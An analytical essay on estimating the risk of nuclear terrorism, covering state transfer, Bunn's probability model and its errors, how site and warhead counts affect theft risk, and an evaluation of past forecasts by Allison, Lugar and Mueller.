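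**A rogue faction.** An officer or scientist may act against his government's wishes, and may not care if other people suffer the retaliation. Leah noted that the source might be an individual such as Khan. A reader of the post suggested that a government could order an attack and then blame an expendable part of its own security services. Press ridiculed the idea on the grounds that no sane leader would stake his life on the mercy of an enemy that had just lost two cities. He is probably right about a nuclear attack. Yet Pakistan gave much the same explanation for Khan, and the United States accepted it and named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally a few months later. That excuse was much easier to accept, because nobody had died from Khan's sales and Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Still, the case shows that a government can survive the discovery of a very serious transfer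 if the victim has reasons to believe its excuse, or to pretend to.

If a ruler expects to lose power and die whatever he does, L is close to zero and the threat of retaliation no longer restrains him. Lieber and Press answer that such a ruler would attack directly, using special forces if his missiles could not reach the target. That is often true, but a ruler whose army no longer obeys him might find a terrorist group more willing. Their argument is also weaker when the motive is money. Litwak worries that North Korea might sell a weapon. A seller needs no long friendship with the buyer, so the short list of sponsors would be less help to investigators, though they would still have only nine nuclear states to consider. Litwak wants the United States to tell North Korea openly that a transfer could lead to a non-nuclear war to remove the regime. This threat might restrain a secure North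 Korean government, but it would do little to restrain one that was already falling.

Some governments might also lose a weapon through carelessness, and threatening to punish them for it can do harm. Since 2006 the United States has said it would hold a state "fully accountable" for helping terrorists to acquire or use nuclear weapons. Litwak discusses whether this should extend to a negligent state such as Pakistan. Fear of punishment could make a government guard its weapons better, but Litwak notes that too much emphasis on punishment weakens the government's incentive to cooperate on security. A government that expected to be attacked if it admitted a theft might also hide the theft when other countries most needed to know about it. Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, therefore treats deliberate transfers and security breaches as separate problems, and looks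 for ways to encourage better security as well as deter transfers.

Lieber and Press make a strong case that a stable government is very unlikely to give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, as most specialists already believed. If they are right, a new nuclear state raises the risk of terrorists getting a weapon mainly through theft, disobedience or the collapse of its government.

### What the statistics can show

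No country is known to have lost a nuclear weapon to terrorists, so the number of losses cannot be used to compare countries. The absence of known losses still sets an upper limit on the risk, as it did for Soviet weapons. Counting one state-year for each year that one country has nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan (since 1998) and North Korea (since 2006) have about 77 in total, while the six older nuclear states have about 420. On the same assumptions of independent risks and no hidden losses, the annual chance of a loss is, with 95 percent confidence, at most about 3.8 percent for a newer state and 0.7 percent for an older one. Over 25 years, those limits would mean a 62 percent chance of a loss from each newer state and 16 percent from each older one. The record is too short to show whether the newer states are just as safe as the older ones or several times more dangerous.

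Researchers have therefore turned to more common events. In *Atoms for Terror?*, Early, Fuhrmann and Li (2013) studied how a country's nuclear programme affects the risk of terrorist incidents that involve nuclear facilities or radioactive material but fall far short of a nuclear explosion. They analysed incidents from 1992 to 2006 and report that the evidence supports a connection. Such a link is plausible, since reactors can be attacked only in countries that have them. But it concerns the number of nuclear sites more than the number of nuclear-armed states. Japan and Sweden, for example, have many nuclear facilities and no nuclear weapons. To isolate the effect of the weapons, researchers would have to compare armed and unarmed countries with similar civil nuclear industries, and only nine countries are armed.

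Brune and Proctor, of Sandia National Laboratories, built an index for 159 countries. They averaged data for 2000 to 2010 and scored each country from 1 to 5 in seven categories. Six categories concern the likelihood of terrorism, including the country's wealth, population growth, political stability, ethnic conflict, wars and alliances, and past terrorist incidents. The sum of these six scores ranged from 9 for Costa Rica to 23 for Iraq. The seventh category measures nuclear capacity, which includes warheads, research reactors, power plants and the capacity of neighbouring countries. China, France, India, Iran, Iraq, Japan, Pakistan and Russia were the most dangerous on the combined measure.

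The index cannot test whether nuclear weapons increase the risk, because Brune and Proctor assume that they do. They count each warhead and reactor as an added danger and never compare the resulting scores with actual thefts or attacks. They acknowledge that they leave out security measures, so a well-guarded warhead counts as much as a poorly guarded one. They also count power reactors, whose fuel is normally unsuitable for weapons.

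Brune and Proctor say they produced the combined ranking by dividing nuclear capacity by the terrorism score, which would make a country look safer as terrorism increased. A country with a nuclear score of 5 would get 0.5 if its terrorism score were 10, but only 0.25 if it were 20. Their published list does not fit this formula. Belgium is in their top group for nuclear capacity but not for terrorism, and Iraq is the reverse, so Belgium should rank above Iraq, but only Iraq is on the combined list. Dividing the terrorism score by nuclear capacity does not fit the list either, because Afghanistan would then rank above Japan, and only Japan is on it. The United States appears in none of their top groups, although it has more power reactors than any other country. The paper was a conference draft whose results Brune and Proctor called very preliminary, and it cannot support a conclusion about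 any particular country.

Incidents short of a nuclear explosion can show whether intruders got in, whether an employee helped them, and how long the owner took to notice, but they are a poor guide to where a terrorist bomb would come from. *50 Years of Terrorism Against the Nuclear Industry* lists 91 attacks on nuclear facilities, transports, scientists and similar targets from 1970 to 2020, with 19 deaths. Western Europe had 42 of the attacks, more than any other region. It has many nuclear plants and had several violent domestic movements in those years, including the Basque separatist group ETA, which attacked the unfinished Lemóniz power station and killed people who worked there. ETA wanted to stop the plant and had no use for a nuclear weapon.

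## 2006: a model of how warheads, sites and attempts affect the risk

No terrorist group is known to have taken a nuclear weapon from a state, so analysts have built models to estimate how much one more warhead adds to the risk. The estimates depend largely on assumptions about thieves, especially whether a bigger stockpile leads to more attempts.

### Models that count material or sites

In his 2006 article, Bunn describes two earlier models in which the risk grows with the size of the nuclear enterprise. In a 1984 analysis for a congressional committee, Edwin Zebroski assumed that the risk from each category of nuclear material was proportional to its quantity, so doubling the amount of plutonium would double the risk from it, even if all of it were in the same vault. In a 1997 Stanford doctoral thesis, Roger Avedon gave every facility with potential bomb material a fixed probability of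 theft, so the risk would double if the number of facilities did.

If each of 100 sites has a 0.1 percent chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 percent. With 200 sites it is 18.1 percent, which is slightly less than double because two thefts sometimes happen in the same year. Cheney's 1991 calculation had the same form, but with warheads instead of sites.

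This kind of model suits accidents, because a pump failure at a reactor in one country does not affect pumps in another. The number of thefts, however, depends on how many attempts people make and how often they succeed. If the number of sites doubles and each keeps its 0.1 percent chance of theft, the expected number of thefts also doubles, which requires more attempts or a higher success rate. The assumption of a fixed chance per site does not explain why either would happen. In *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it*, Bunn (2020) notes that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can study a site's defences beforehand and preferentially strike the most vulnerable site.

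The assumption is more reasonable for thefts by employees. Most of the Russian thieves of the early 1990s were employees who stole because they had the opportunity, and another plant with unpaid workers would have given more people that opportunity. The number of attempts by employees probably does grow with the number of sites, or more precisely with the number of people who have access to the material.

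### A few groups and a few attempts

Bunn starts from the groups that want a bomb. Let N be the number of groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and have some chance of success. In any year, each has a probability a of making a serious acquisition attempt, and the model allows at most one attempt per group per year. The average number of attempts a year is therefore

A = N × a

In Bunn's model, a group that tries to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one chooses one of four routes: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on the black market, or deliberate transfer by a state. For each route, Bunn multiplies the chance that the group chooses it by the chance that it succeeds if chosen. He then adds the four products to get the chance that an attempt succeeds.

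The group must still turn what it has into a bomb that works, with probability w, and then deliver and detonate it, with probability d. The chance s that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is

s = (sum of the four products) × w × d

An attempt fails to end in an explosion with probability 1 − s. With A attempts a year, the annual probability p of a terrorist nuclear explosion is

p = 1 − (1 − s)^A

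This is the formula for risk over many years, with attempts in place of years. It doesn't include the number of warheads or the number of sites. An added warhead can raise the risk only if it changes one of the inputs, for instance by making a theft more likely to succeed or encouraging a group to try more often.

In Bunn's numerical example, two groups each have a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year. That gives 0.6 attempts a year, or six a decade.

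| Route | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black-market purchase | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Transfer by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All four | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

One attempt in five therefore produces a weapon or material. Bunn assumes a 40 percent chance that the group can then make a working bomb and a 70 percent chance that it delivers and detonates it:

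s = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

p = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

Over ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

The result is a 3.4 percent chance of an attack each year and a 29 percent chance over a decade.

Two equations in the published article contain misprints. The article prints the product for transfer by a state as 0.2 × 0.5 instead of 0.2 × 0.05, which would raise s to 0.081. The equation for the annual probability has (0.056)^0.6 instead of (1 − 0.056)^0.6, which would give an 82 percent chance of an attack each year. Bunn's results, 0.056 and 0.034, are correct.

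Bunn also puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 29 percent chance means an expected loss of $1.17 trillion a decade. Even a 1 percent chance per decade would mean a loss of $40 billion in expectation. He uses these figures to argue that large spending on prevention would be worthwhile even if his probabilities were far too high.

### Where the inputs come from

The inputs are judgements, some better supported than others. Bunn counted between three and six known acquisition attempts in the previous fifteen years. If two groups were active for most of that time, they had about 30 yearly chances to make an attempt, so each had a 10 to 20 percent chance of making one in a given year. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. If he had used the recorded rates, the chance of an attack over a decade would have been 11 to 21 percent.

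All the known attempts failed, but this is only weak evidence about whether a 20 percent success rate for getting material is realistic. At that rate, three attempts would all fail 51 percent of the time, and six would all fail 26 percent of the time. The evidence on which route groups would choose is also thin. Bunn knew of no confirmed attempt to get a weapon from a state, and he concedes that his 20 percent estimate for groups choosing that route may be too high.

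Bunn's 2017 paper on the risk to Japan uses the same model with two new sets of inputs. The pessimistic set gives groups a 50 percent chance of choosing the black market and only a 5 percent chance of approaching a state, which fits the known cases better. It produces a risk of 27 percent a decade, close to the earlier result. The optimistic set produces 0.78 percent.

The gap between these two results comes mostly from assumptions about the groups. The pessimistic set has six attempts a decade, compared with one in the optimistic set. The chance that an attempt produces material and the chance of making a working bomb from it are each about twice as high in the pessimistic set, and the chance of delivering and detonating the bomb is 1.75 times as high. Only the chance of getting material depends directly on how states look after their stockpiles. The other three assumptions together make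 the risk about twenty times as high, so two analysts could differ by that much even if they agreed about the world's warheads and sites.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, think such differences make the totals misleading. An insurer can work out how often young men crash their cars because it has records of many crashes, but nobody has such records for nuclear terrorism. The inputs are therefore degrees of belief, and two analysts can each be consistent and still disagree. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", one that nobody can meaningfully measure, and note that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. Downes and Hobbs would rather use models to identify where experts disagree, and do more research on how terrorists make decisions and adapt to security measures.

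Bunn does not claim that 29 percent is the true figure, and he invites readers to use their own numbers. His main purpose is to make assumptions explicit and compare policies. Errors in the inputs affect comparisons less than totals. If the true chance of making a working bomb is half what he assumed, the risk falls by nearly half with or without better guards, so better guards still reduce it by about the same proportion. But a comparison can still be wrong if the model leaves out something important or the arithmetic contains a mistake.

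### Better guards or better counterterrorism

Bunn works through two hypothetical policies. In the security case, better protection halves the chance that a theft by outsiders or insiders succeeds. It cuts the chance of a successful black-market purchase by only 40 percent, because better guards can't recover material that is already missing. Each group also becomes 20 percent less likely to make an attempt because it sees worse prospects.

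The four products then become 0.02, 0.045, 0.036 and 0.01, which add up to 0.111 instead of 0.20. The chance that an attempt ends in an explosion falls to 0.111 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.031, and the number of attempts falls from 0.6 to 0.48 a year, or 4.8 a decade:

1 − (1 − 0.031)^4.8 = 0.14

The chance of an attack over ten years falls from 29 to 14 percent, as Bunn found.

In the counterterrorism case, police and intelligence work removes 20 percent of the groups and reduces the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 percent. Bunn calculates that this lowers the ten-year figure to 9.4 percent, a threefold reduction. But he applies the 40 percent reduction to 0.034, the annual probability of an attack, when he should apply it to 0.056, the probability that a single attempt leads to one. The annual figure already reflects the fact that there are only 0.6 attempts a year, and he then allows for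 the number of attempts again. The consistent calculation is

0.056 × 0.6 = 0.034 per attempt

1 − (1 − 0.034)^4.8 = 0.15

By coincidence, the corrected chance per attempt is also 0.034, which makes the error harder to spot. The policy roughly halves the risk, from 29 to 15 percent.

Counterterrorism looks clearly better than guarding the material in the published figures, with a ten-year risk of 9.4 percent compared with 14 percent, but the two are about equal once the figures are corrected. The correction doesn't affect Bunn's recommendation, because he wanted both policies. If their effects simply multiply, together they would reduce the ten-year risk to about 7 percent.

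Bunn also assumes the percentage by which each policy reduces an input. He warns that terrorists might respond to stronger guards by recruiting more people, buying better weapons or changing their tactics. In that case their chance of success would fall by less than he assumed, and the upgrades would cost more than they first appeared to.

### A thousand bombs or ten

In Bunn's view, a single site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten. A group needs material for only one bomb, and either site has more than that. The risk depends on whether the group can get in and out, or find an employee to help it, and a larger stock makes neither easier.

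His later paper calculates the risk at a single site by multiplying the chance that somebody attempts a theft there, the chance that the theft succeeds, and the chance that the thieves can make a bomb from what they steal. The quantity of material at the site mainly affects the last of these. A gram of plutonium is too little for a bomb, so the risk rises steeply as the site's stock approaches the amount a bomb needs, and is nearly flat once the stock is comfortably above that amount. Bunn's doctoral thesis, *Guardians at the Gates of Hell* (2007), uses similar factors to rank sites and transports by risk.

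By the same reasoning, the effect of reducing stockpiles depends on which sites still hold material. If governments eliminated 99 percent of the world's nearly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material but left a little at every site, almost 20 tonnes would remain, enough for hundreds of bombs, and the chance of a theft might barely change. Completely emptying the ten worst-guarded sites might cut the world total by well under 1 percent but could reduce the risk a great deal.

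A large stock at a single site could make a theft much worse, even if no more likely, because a group that broke in might take enough material for several bombs. Bunn also points out that terrorists who had used one bomb could claim to have more. Governments would take that claim more seriously if they knew the site had lost a large quantity.

New sites are different, because each one adds a chance that nuclear material is badly guarded. Bunn adds that the same money buys better security when there are fewer sites to protect. In his 2020 lecture, he says that "no engineer in his or her right mind would design" a system like the world's nuclear stocks, which have hundreds of nodes and little or no central control, and where the failure of any one node could be catastrophic.

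Most power stations do not count as sites in this sense, because a group could not readily use their fuel, fresh or spent, in a bomb. A country that builds ten ordinary reactors therefore adds ten possible targets for sabotage, but may not add any sites where a group could get bomb material. If it also builds a plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, that plant does count as a site.

Although Bunn criticises Avedon, he sometimes reasons in a similar way. His 2017 paper counts about 20 seizures of stolen HEU or plutonium in 25 years, during which some 300 facilities held such material. From this he calculates a rate of about one theft per 400 facility-years, and he recommends having fewer facilities partly because this means fewer facility-years. The rate is a fair summary of the past, although several seizures may have come from one theft and many involved only grams. But it doesn't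 predict the risk at a new site well, because most of the thefts were in Russia, many of them from a few places. The risk at a new site could be far above the average if its security were like Russia's in 1993, or far below it if it had excellent guards and honest, well-paid staff.

### Four ways the risk could grow

Bunn acknowledges that the choice of model usually introduces far more uncertainty than the values of the inputs, but he does not try to measure how much. The table below compares what happens under different models when either the number of warheads or the number of sites doubles. The numbers are invented for illustration. The percentages in different rows measure different events, so the useful comparison is across each row.

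| Case | What the percentage measures | At the start | Twice the warheads, same sites | Twice the sites, same warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent losses.** Each of 10,000 warheads has a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss a year | At least one loss in a year | 9.5% | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| **Fixed attempts.** Groups make 0.6 attempts a year, each with a 20% chance | At least one acquisition in a year | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
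| **Weakest site.** Each of 50 sites has a 1% chance of being badly guarded | At least one badly guarded site | 39.5% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| **State collapse.** A state with 200 warheads has a 1% chance of collapse a year | A collapse in a year | 1%, exposing 200 warheads | 1%, exposing 400 warheads | 1%, exposing 200 warheads |

The popular argument that every added warhead is one more chance for something to go wrong assumes that warheads are lost independently. That assumption fits events that affect warheads separately, such as a clerk misplacing one, but not a planned theft, because a group chooses its target and a second warhead on the same rack gives the group no new way in.

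If the number of attempts is fixed, doubling the number of warheads or sites doesn't change the risk. This result comes from the simplest version of Bunn's model, which holds every success rate constant. That version is too optimistic about new sites, because they would give groups more targets to choose from, and the easiest might be easier than any available before.

In the weakest-site case, the risk depends mainly on whether at least one site is badly guarded. If 1 percent of sites are badly guarded, the chance that at least one exists is 39.5 percent with 50 sites, 63.4 percent with 100 and 86.6 percent with 200. The second doubling adds slightly less than the first. Once a weak site almost certainly exists, more sites make little difference unless they are even weaker or easier for a particular group to reach.

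A weak site is an opportunity, and it becomes dangerous only when somebody tries to exploit it. Suppose a group always finds the weakest site, and that an attempt has a 40 percent chance of success if a badly guarded site exists and a 5 percent chance if none does. With 50 sites, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.395 × 0.40 + 0.605 × 0.05 = 0.19

With 100 sites, the risk is 0.27. Doubling the number of sites therefore raises the risk by a little under half, while doubling the warheads at existing sites leaves it unchanged. Better security can offset the effect of adding sites. If the number of sites doubles but the share that is badly guarded falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one site is badly guarded stays at about 39 percent.

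These figures assume that each site's security is independent of the others', which is too simple. Sites in the same country tend to be about as secure as national rules require, so weak sites often come in groups. If the 50 sites are spread evenly across ten countries, and each country has a 1 percent chance of weak rules, the chance that at least one country is weak is only 9.6 percent, but all five of that country's sites would then be weak at once. Where new sites are built therefore matters more. Ten more in a country with strict rules may add almost nothing to the risk, while the first site in a country with poor rules could become the world's easiest target. Bunn also notes that a site with the same fence faces a greater threat in Pakistan than in Canada, because violent groups in Pakistan have more people and better access.

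Of the four cases, state collapse comes closest to justifying the fear of large arsenals. Having more warheads doesn't make a country more likely to collapse, but a collapse may leave all of its warheads with unpaid guards, divided commanders or nobody in charge. Many people could then take or sell a weapon without having planned to, and Bunn's assumption of a few attempts by a few groups would no longer hold. Once the guards have gone, the losses could be nearly independent, and the popular argument would then be nearly right. If each exposed warhead had an independent 0.1 percent chance of reaching a terrorist group, the chance of at least one doing so would be 18 percent with 200 warheads and 33 percent with 400.

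Bunn cites an account by Nikolai Sokov of a case that came close to this. Soldiers used cannon fire to dig a trench in a runway and scare off a crowd so that they could fly nuclear weapons away. The soldiers were still obeying their commanders' orders.

### When the number of warheads matters

As long as the state holds together, an added warhead raises the risk very little if it goes into an existing store with the same guards, the same staff and no extra journeys. In practice those conditions often fail, because larger arsenals usually need more work and more people, and both can add to the risk.

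Transport is probably the clearest example. Warheads need maintenance, and a state that services them at a central plant must move them there and back. If each warhead makes one round trip every ten years, an arsenal of 200 needs 20 round trips a year and one of 2,000 needs 200. A convoy on a public road has no permanent fences or vault to protect it. Bunn counts each transport leg as a separate target, so more journeys raise the chance that one of them is badly protected, just as more sites do. A state can make fewer journeys by moving several warheads at a time, but then a successful attack exposes more of them.

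The number of employees may matter even more, since every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known involved an insider. Bunn observes that a larger group of people with access is more likely to include "a bad apple". Treating the risks as independent is much more reasonable for employees than for warheads, because each employee makes his own decisions. If every person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one new thief that year is 9.5 percent in a workforce of 1,000 and 18.1 percent in a workforce of 2,000. Whether extra warheads require extra people depends on the work. A bunker that goes from 50 warheads to 100 may not need more guards, but the technicians who inspect and repair the warheads will have twice as much to do.

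The number of people with access to nuclear material can also affect the black market, because insiders can steal material and sell it. In Bunn's example, purchase accounts for 0.06 of the 0.20 chance of acquisition, and nearly all the material for sale would come from thieves with no link to terrorists. A country that employs more people around HEU or plutonium and pays them badly may increase the black-market supply, even if no terrorist group tries to enter one of its sites. Terrorists would make the same number of attempts, but more of their attempts to buy would succeed.

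Large flows of material are another reason to look beyond the number of bombs in store. Guards can count warheads, but a plant that dissolves, mixes and shapes uranium or plutonium measures its stock with some error, which usually grows with the amount it handles. If a plant that processes 100 kilograms of U-235 a year can account for it only to within 1 percent, a missing kilogram could pass unnoticed. With the same percentage error at 5,000 kilograms a year, 50 kilograms could go unnoticed, twice the IAEA's significant quantity. The missing uranium at Apollo was hard to explain for much the same reason.

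Japan shows how storing plutonium and processing it affect the risk of theft differently. When Bunn wrote his paper, the country had more than ten tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, over a thousand significant quantities, so another tonne in a sealed store would have added little to the risk. But he urged Japan to consider a moratorium on reprocessing, partly because bulk processing gives insiders a better chance to remove material unnoticed.

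Dispersal is the most direct way a larger arsenal can become less secure. A state that puts its new warheads on trucks, aircraft or ships at several bases adds sites, journeys and people with access. Short-range weapons such as Pakistan's Nasr are the worst in this respect. Twenty of them in forward positions could easily pose a greater risk of theft than several hundred in one guarded depot.

A growing stock could also tempt someone senior in a government to sell some of it. Bunn thought in 2020 that theft from North Korea was very unlikely, since the country had only a few bombs' worth of plutonium under tight control. But he wondered whether, as stocks grew, an official there might one day secretly sell material, as Khan had sold technology. A ruler with material for five bombs would surely notice if one bomb's worth disappeared and could hardly spare it, but if there were enough for fifty,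 the loss might be easier to hide and a sale easier to contemplate. This is speculation, but it gives a reason to care about the size of a stock that is separate from physical security.

Because handling warheads adds to the risk of theft, retiring them can increase that risk for a time, even while it makes nuclear war less destructive. To dismantle a warhead, a state has to take it out of its bunker, transport it and turn a countable object into parts and nuclear material that it must go on guarding. In 2020, Bunn estimated that less than a third of the world's plutonium and HEU was inside weapons. The lasting benefit for nuclear security comes when the state closes the old depot, or dilutes the uranium so that nobody can use it in a bomb without enriching it again.

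## 2004 to 2026: forecasts of nuclear terrorism and how they turned out

Bunn's 29 percent figure came from a worked example, but other forecasters committed to dates that have now passed without a terrorist nuclear explosion. Mauro Medico, director of the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, said in May 2026 that there had still been no case of nuclear terrorism, according to the Kazakh news agency Kazinform's *UN warns of a growing threat of nuclear terrorism as technology develops* (2026). But the absence of an attack does not refute a forecast that gave one a 51 percent chance, and both sides usually interpret the years without an attack less carefully than they should.

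### Allison's bets

Graham Allison made the best-known forecast in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*. He argued that an attack was inevitable on the current path, but that affordable measures could prevent it. Early readers told him that officials in Washington would want to know how likely an attack was in the near future. He therefore added that, without significant new preventive measures, terrorists were "more likely than not" to succeed in the decade ahead.

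In a 2018 article about the forecast, Allison says it referred to a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world. John Mueller, in a chapter published by the Cato Institute, quotes the book as predicting an attack "on America", which would be a bolder forecast. No such attack happened in America or anywhere else.

Allison also bet several colleagues $51 of his money against $49 of theirs that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before 31 December 2014. If p is the probability of an attack by then, his average gain in dollars was

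49p − 51(1 − p) = 100p − 51

The bet therefore made sense only for someone who thought the probability was at least 51 percent. At Bunn's estimate of 29 percent, Allison would have lost $22 on average. As Allison describes them, the bets also had no exception for successful prevention, although the forecast in his book did.

He was happy to lose, and in 2018 he repeated the forecast. His gut told him that the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 was "51 percent or higher". He was judging the situation at the end of 2017, when three years of that decade had already passed quietly. A 51 percent chance over ten years requires an annual probability of 6.9 percent, but over the remaining seven years it requires 9.7 percent. The unchanged figure was thus a more alarming forecast than the original. (His conclusion speaks of "the next decade", which could run to about 2028, but only the dated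 version can be scored.)

Mueller also found an earlier failed forecast. In 1995 Allison wrote that, without a determined programme of action, there was "every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade. Allison gave no probability, so no one can measure how wrong the forecast was.

### The Lugar survey

Senator Richard Lugar, a co-founder of the Nunn-Lugar programme, surveyed a much larger group, sending questionnaires to 132 experts on proliferation and security in late 2004 and early 2005. Eighty-five replied, including Allison, Nunn, Litwak and Potter. Lugar writes in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) that he chose people whose opinions he respected, left out officials then serving in the administration, and did not intend the survey to be a scientific poll. He published the respondents' names but not who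 gave which answer.

Two of the questions were about the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world. The median answers were 10 percent over five years and 20 percent over ten, and the averages were 16.4 and 29.2 percent. Of the 82 people who answered the five-year question, six put the risk at or near zero and nine put it at 50 percent or more. Those nine answers pulled the average well above the median.

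The ten-year average is almost the same as Bunn's 29 percent, but it does not independently confirm his result. The survey question included attacks by governments, although most respondents thought terrorists were more likely to attack. Lugar wrote that the experts saw the danger of an attack as "increasing over time", but their answers about nuclear attack imply a roughly constant risk. A 10 percent risk in each of two five-year periods gives a ten-year risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, which is very close to the ten-year median.

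Lugar suggested a combined risk of up to 70 percent over ten years for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024), which traces how other writers used the survey, lists a headline by the environmental group Bellona that misreported this as a 70 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist act. The paper also quotes Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal, who argued that arms experts are inclined to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable.

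Lugar also asked how many new countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which allows a partial check on that suspicion. Of 77 respondents, 60 expected between two and five within ten years, and 46 of 63 expected between four and ten within twenty. Only North Korea has tested its first weapon since then, and it may already have had a working one when the experts replied. Eight respondents had predicted fewer than two new countries within ten years, and three had predicted fewer than two within twenty. In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), one respondent called the group's findings pessimistic.

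Most of the experts greatly overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread to new states. That doesn't prove that they also overestimated the risk of an attack. But any who believed that new nuclear states would make an attack more likely probably gave higher estimates of that risk because they expected too many such states.

### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller starts from the obstacles a group would face. In the plot he describes in the Cato chapter, corrupt insiders, brokers and couriers must all stay loyal, although any of them might cheat the group or go to the police. The group must get the material out of the country while the authorities search for it. It needs specialists who can disappear from normal life without making their families suspicious, and a workshop that stays secret for months. It must then smuggle the finished device to competent accomplices in the target country.

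In a 2008 paper for a University of Chicago seminar, Mueller divided the task into about twenty barriers. If a group has an even chance of overcoming each, its chance of overcoming all of them is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If its chance at each barrier is one in three, the result is about one in 3.5 billion. Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?* quotes his conclusion that the likelihood of a terrorist bomb "seems to be vanishingly small".

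These results depend heavily on the inputs. With an 80 percent chance at each barrier, the group would succeed about once in 87 attempts. The number of barriers is also partly arbitrary. If an analyst splits a barrier with a one-in-three chance of success into two barriers with that same chance each, the final probability falls to a third of what it was, even though there is no new evidence about terrorists.

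Mueller's multiplication also treats the barriers as independent, although a group disciplined enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next, as with the stages of Levi's plot. Suppose that one group in 100 is exceptional and has a 90 percent chance at each barrier, while the others have about 33 percent. The average chance at the first barrier is still one in three. But the chance that a group picked at random overcomes all twenty is now

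0.01 × 0.9^20 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 820

That is roughly four million times Mueller's lower figure, and nearly all of it comes from the exceptional groups. The numbers are invented, but they show why the risk can depend more on one very capable group than on the average of all groups.

Mueller also argues that hardly anyone has tried, a point that doesn't depend on multiplying probabilities. He cites the researcher Anne Stenersen, who found that files on a recovered al Qaeda computer showed a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on unconventional weapons, apparently none of it nuclear. Aum Shinrikyo seems to have spent $30 million on its nerve gas programme alone. Mueller also cites two men, one of them the supposed buyer, who told the journalist Lawrence Wright that al Qaeda's uranium purchase in Sudan never took place. One computer is a small sample, and the testimony about Sudan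 now conflicts. Still, this evidence is more useful than the twenty barriers because it bears on the number of attempts, which greatly affects the result of Bunn's model.

### What two quiet decades can show

Allison defended his record by comparing it to a slightly weighted coin. If a coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, one toss of tails proves very little, and two in a row will happen about one time in four. He thought it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to show statistically that he was wrong.

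Allison is about right by the usual standard. Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis if what happened had less than a 5 percent chance under it, and the chance of n decades without an attack, 0.49^n, does not fall below 0.05 until n is 5, or half a century. But his example assumes that the coin's weighting is known, whereas people disagree about the real chance of an attack. A few tosses can favour one estimate over another long before they rule either out. The table compares how likely two decades without an attack were under different forecasts.

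| Forecast for each decade | Chance of one quiet decade | Chance of two | How far two quiet decades favour a 1 percent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (Allison) | 49% | 24% | 4.1 to 1 |
| 29% (Bunn's example) | 71% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 20% (median in Lugar's survey) | 80% | 64% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 1 to 1 |
| About 1 in 300 million (Mueller's lower figure, taken as annual) | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 0.98 to 1 |

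The 1 percent forecast is for a decade, or about 0.1 percent a year. The chance of two decades without a nuclear terrorist attack was 0.49², or 24 percent, under Allison's forecast and 0.99², or 98 percent, under the 1 percent forecast. The record therefore favours the 1 percent forecast over Allison's by about four to one, but over Bunn's 29 percent by only about two to one.

How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they believed beforehand. A person who found Allison's forecast and the 1 percent forecast equally plausible in 2004 should now give Allison's a weight of about 20 percent and the other about 80 percent. Their estimate of the risk over the following decade would fall from 26 percent to 11 percent, which is still serious. Someone who had been 90 percent sure that Allison was right should still be about 69 percent sure.

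Allison's 2004 forecast is hard to compare with what happened because it assumed no significant new preventive measures, and governments took many. In 2010, for instance, Ukraine held enough weapons-usable material for about 15 bombs at sites including Sevastopol and Kharkiv. All of it had left the country by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings in eastern Ukraine. If Allison's initial estimate was right and such measures then cut the annual risk by three quarters, the chance of two decades without a nuclear terrorist attack would have been about 70 percent, and the absence of one would be little evidence against his forecast.

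This is a much better defence of the first forecast than of the second. By 2018 Allison had taken the preventive measures into account, and he thought new dangers had outpaced them. These included North Korea's growing arsenal and the possibility that the United States would abandon the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which it did in May 2018. He had also counted most of the Islamic State's defeat among the gains. By his own reasoning, the second decade should have been about as dangerous as the first, so he would need another way to explain why no nuclear terrorist attack followed.

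In *We Need to Speak Honestly About Nuclear Threats* (2016), Mauroni, who directed a US Air Force centre for the study of unconventional weapons, offers two explanations for the absence of nuclear terrorist attacks. He credits well-funded counterterrorism and the protection of nuclear material, and he suggests that terrorist leaders may have found the task much harder than they expected. The absence of attacks is consistent with both. If defences had been stopping capable groups, some plots would probably have advanced far before failing, but the known buyers got little further than dealing with sellers who probably had nothing to sell. However, the American campaign against al Qaeda may have prevented other plots from starting, and these would not appear in the record.

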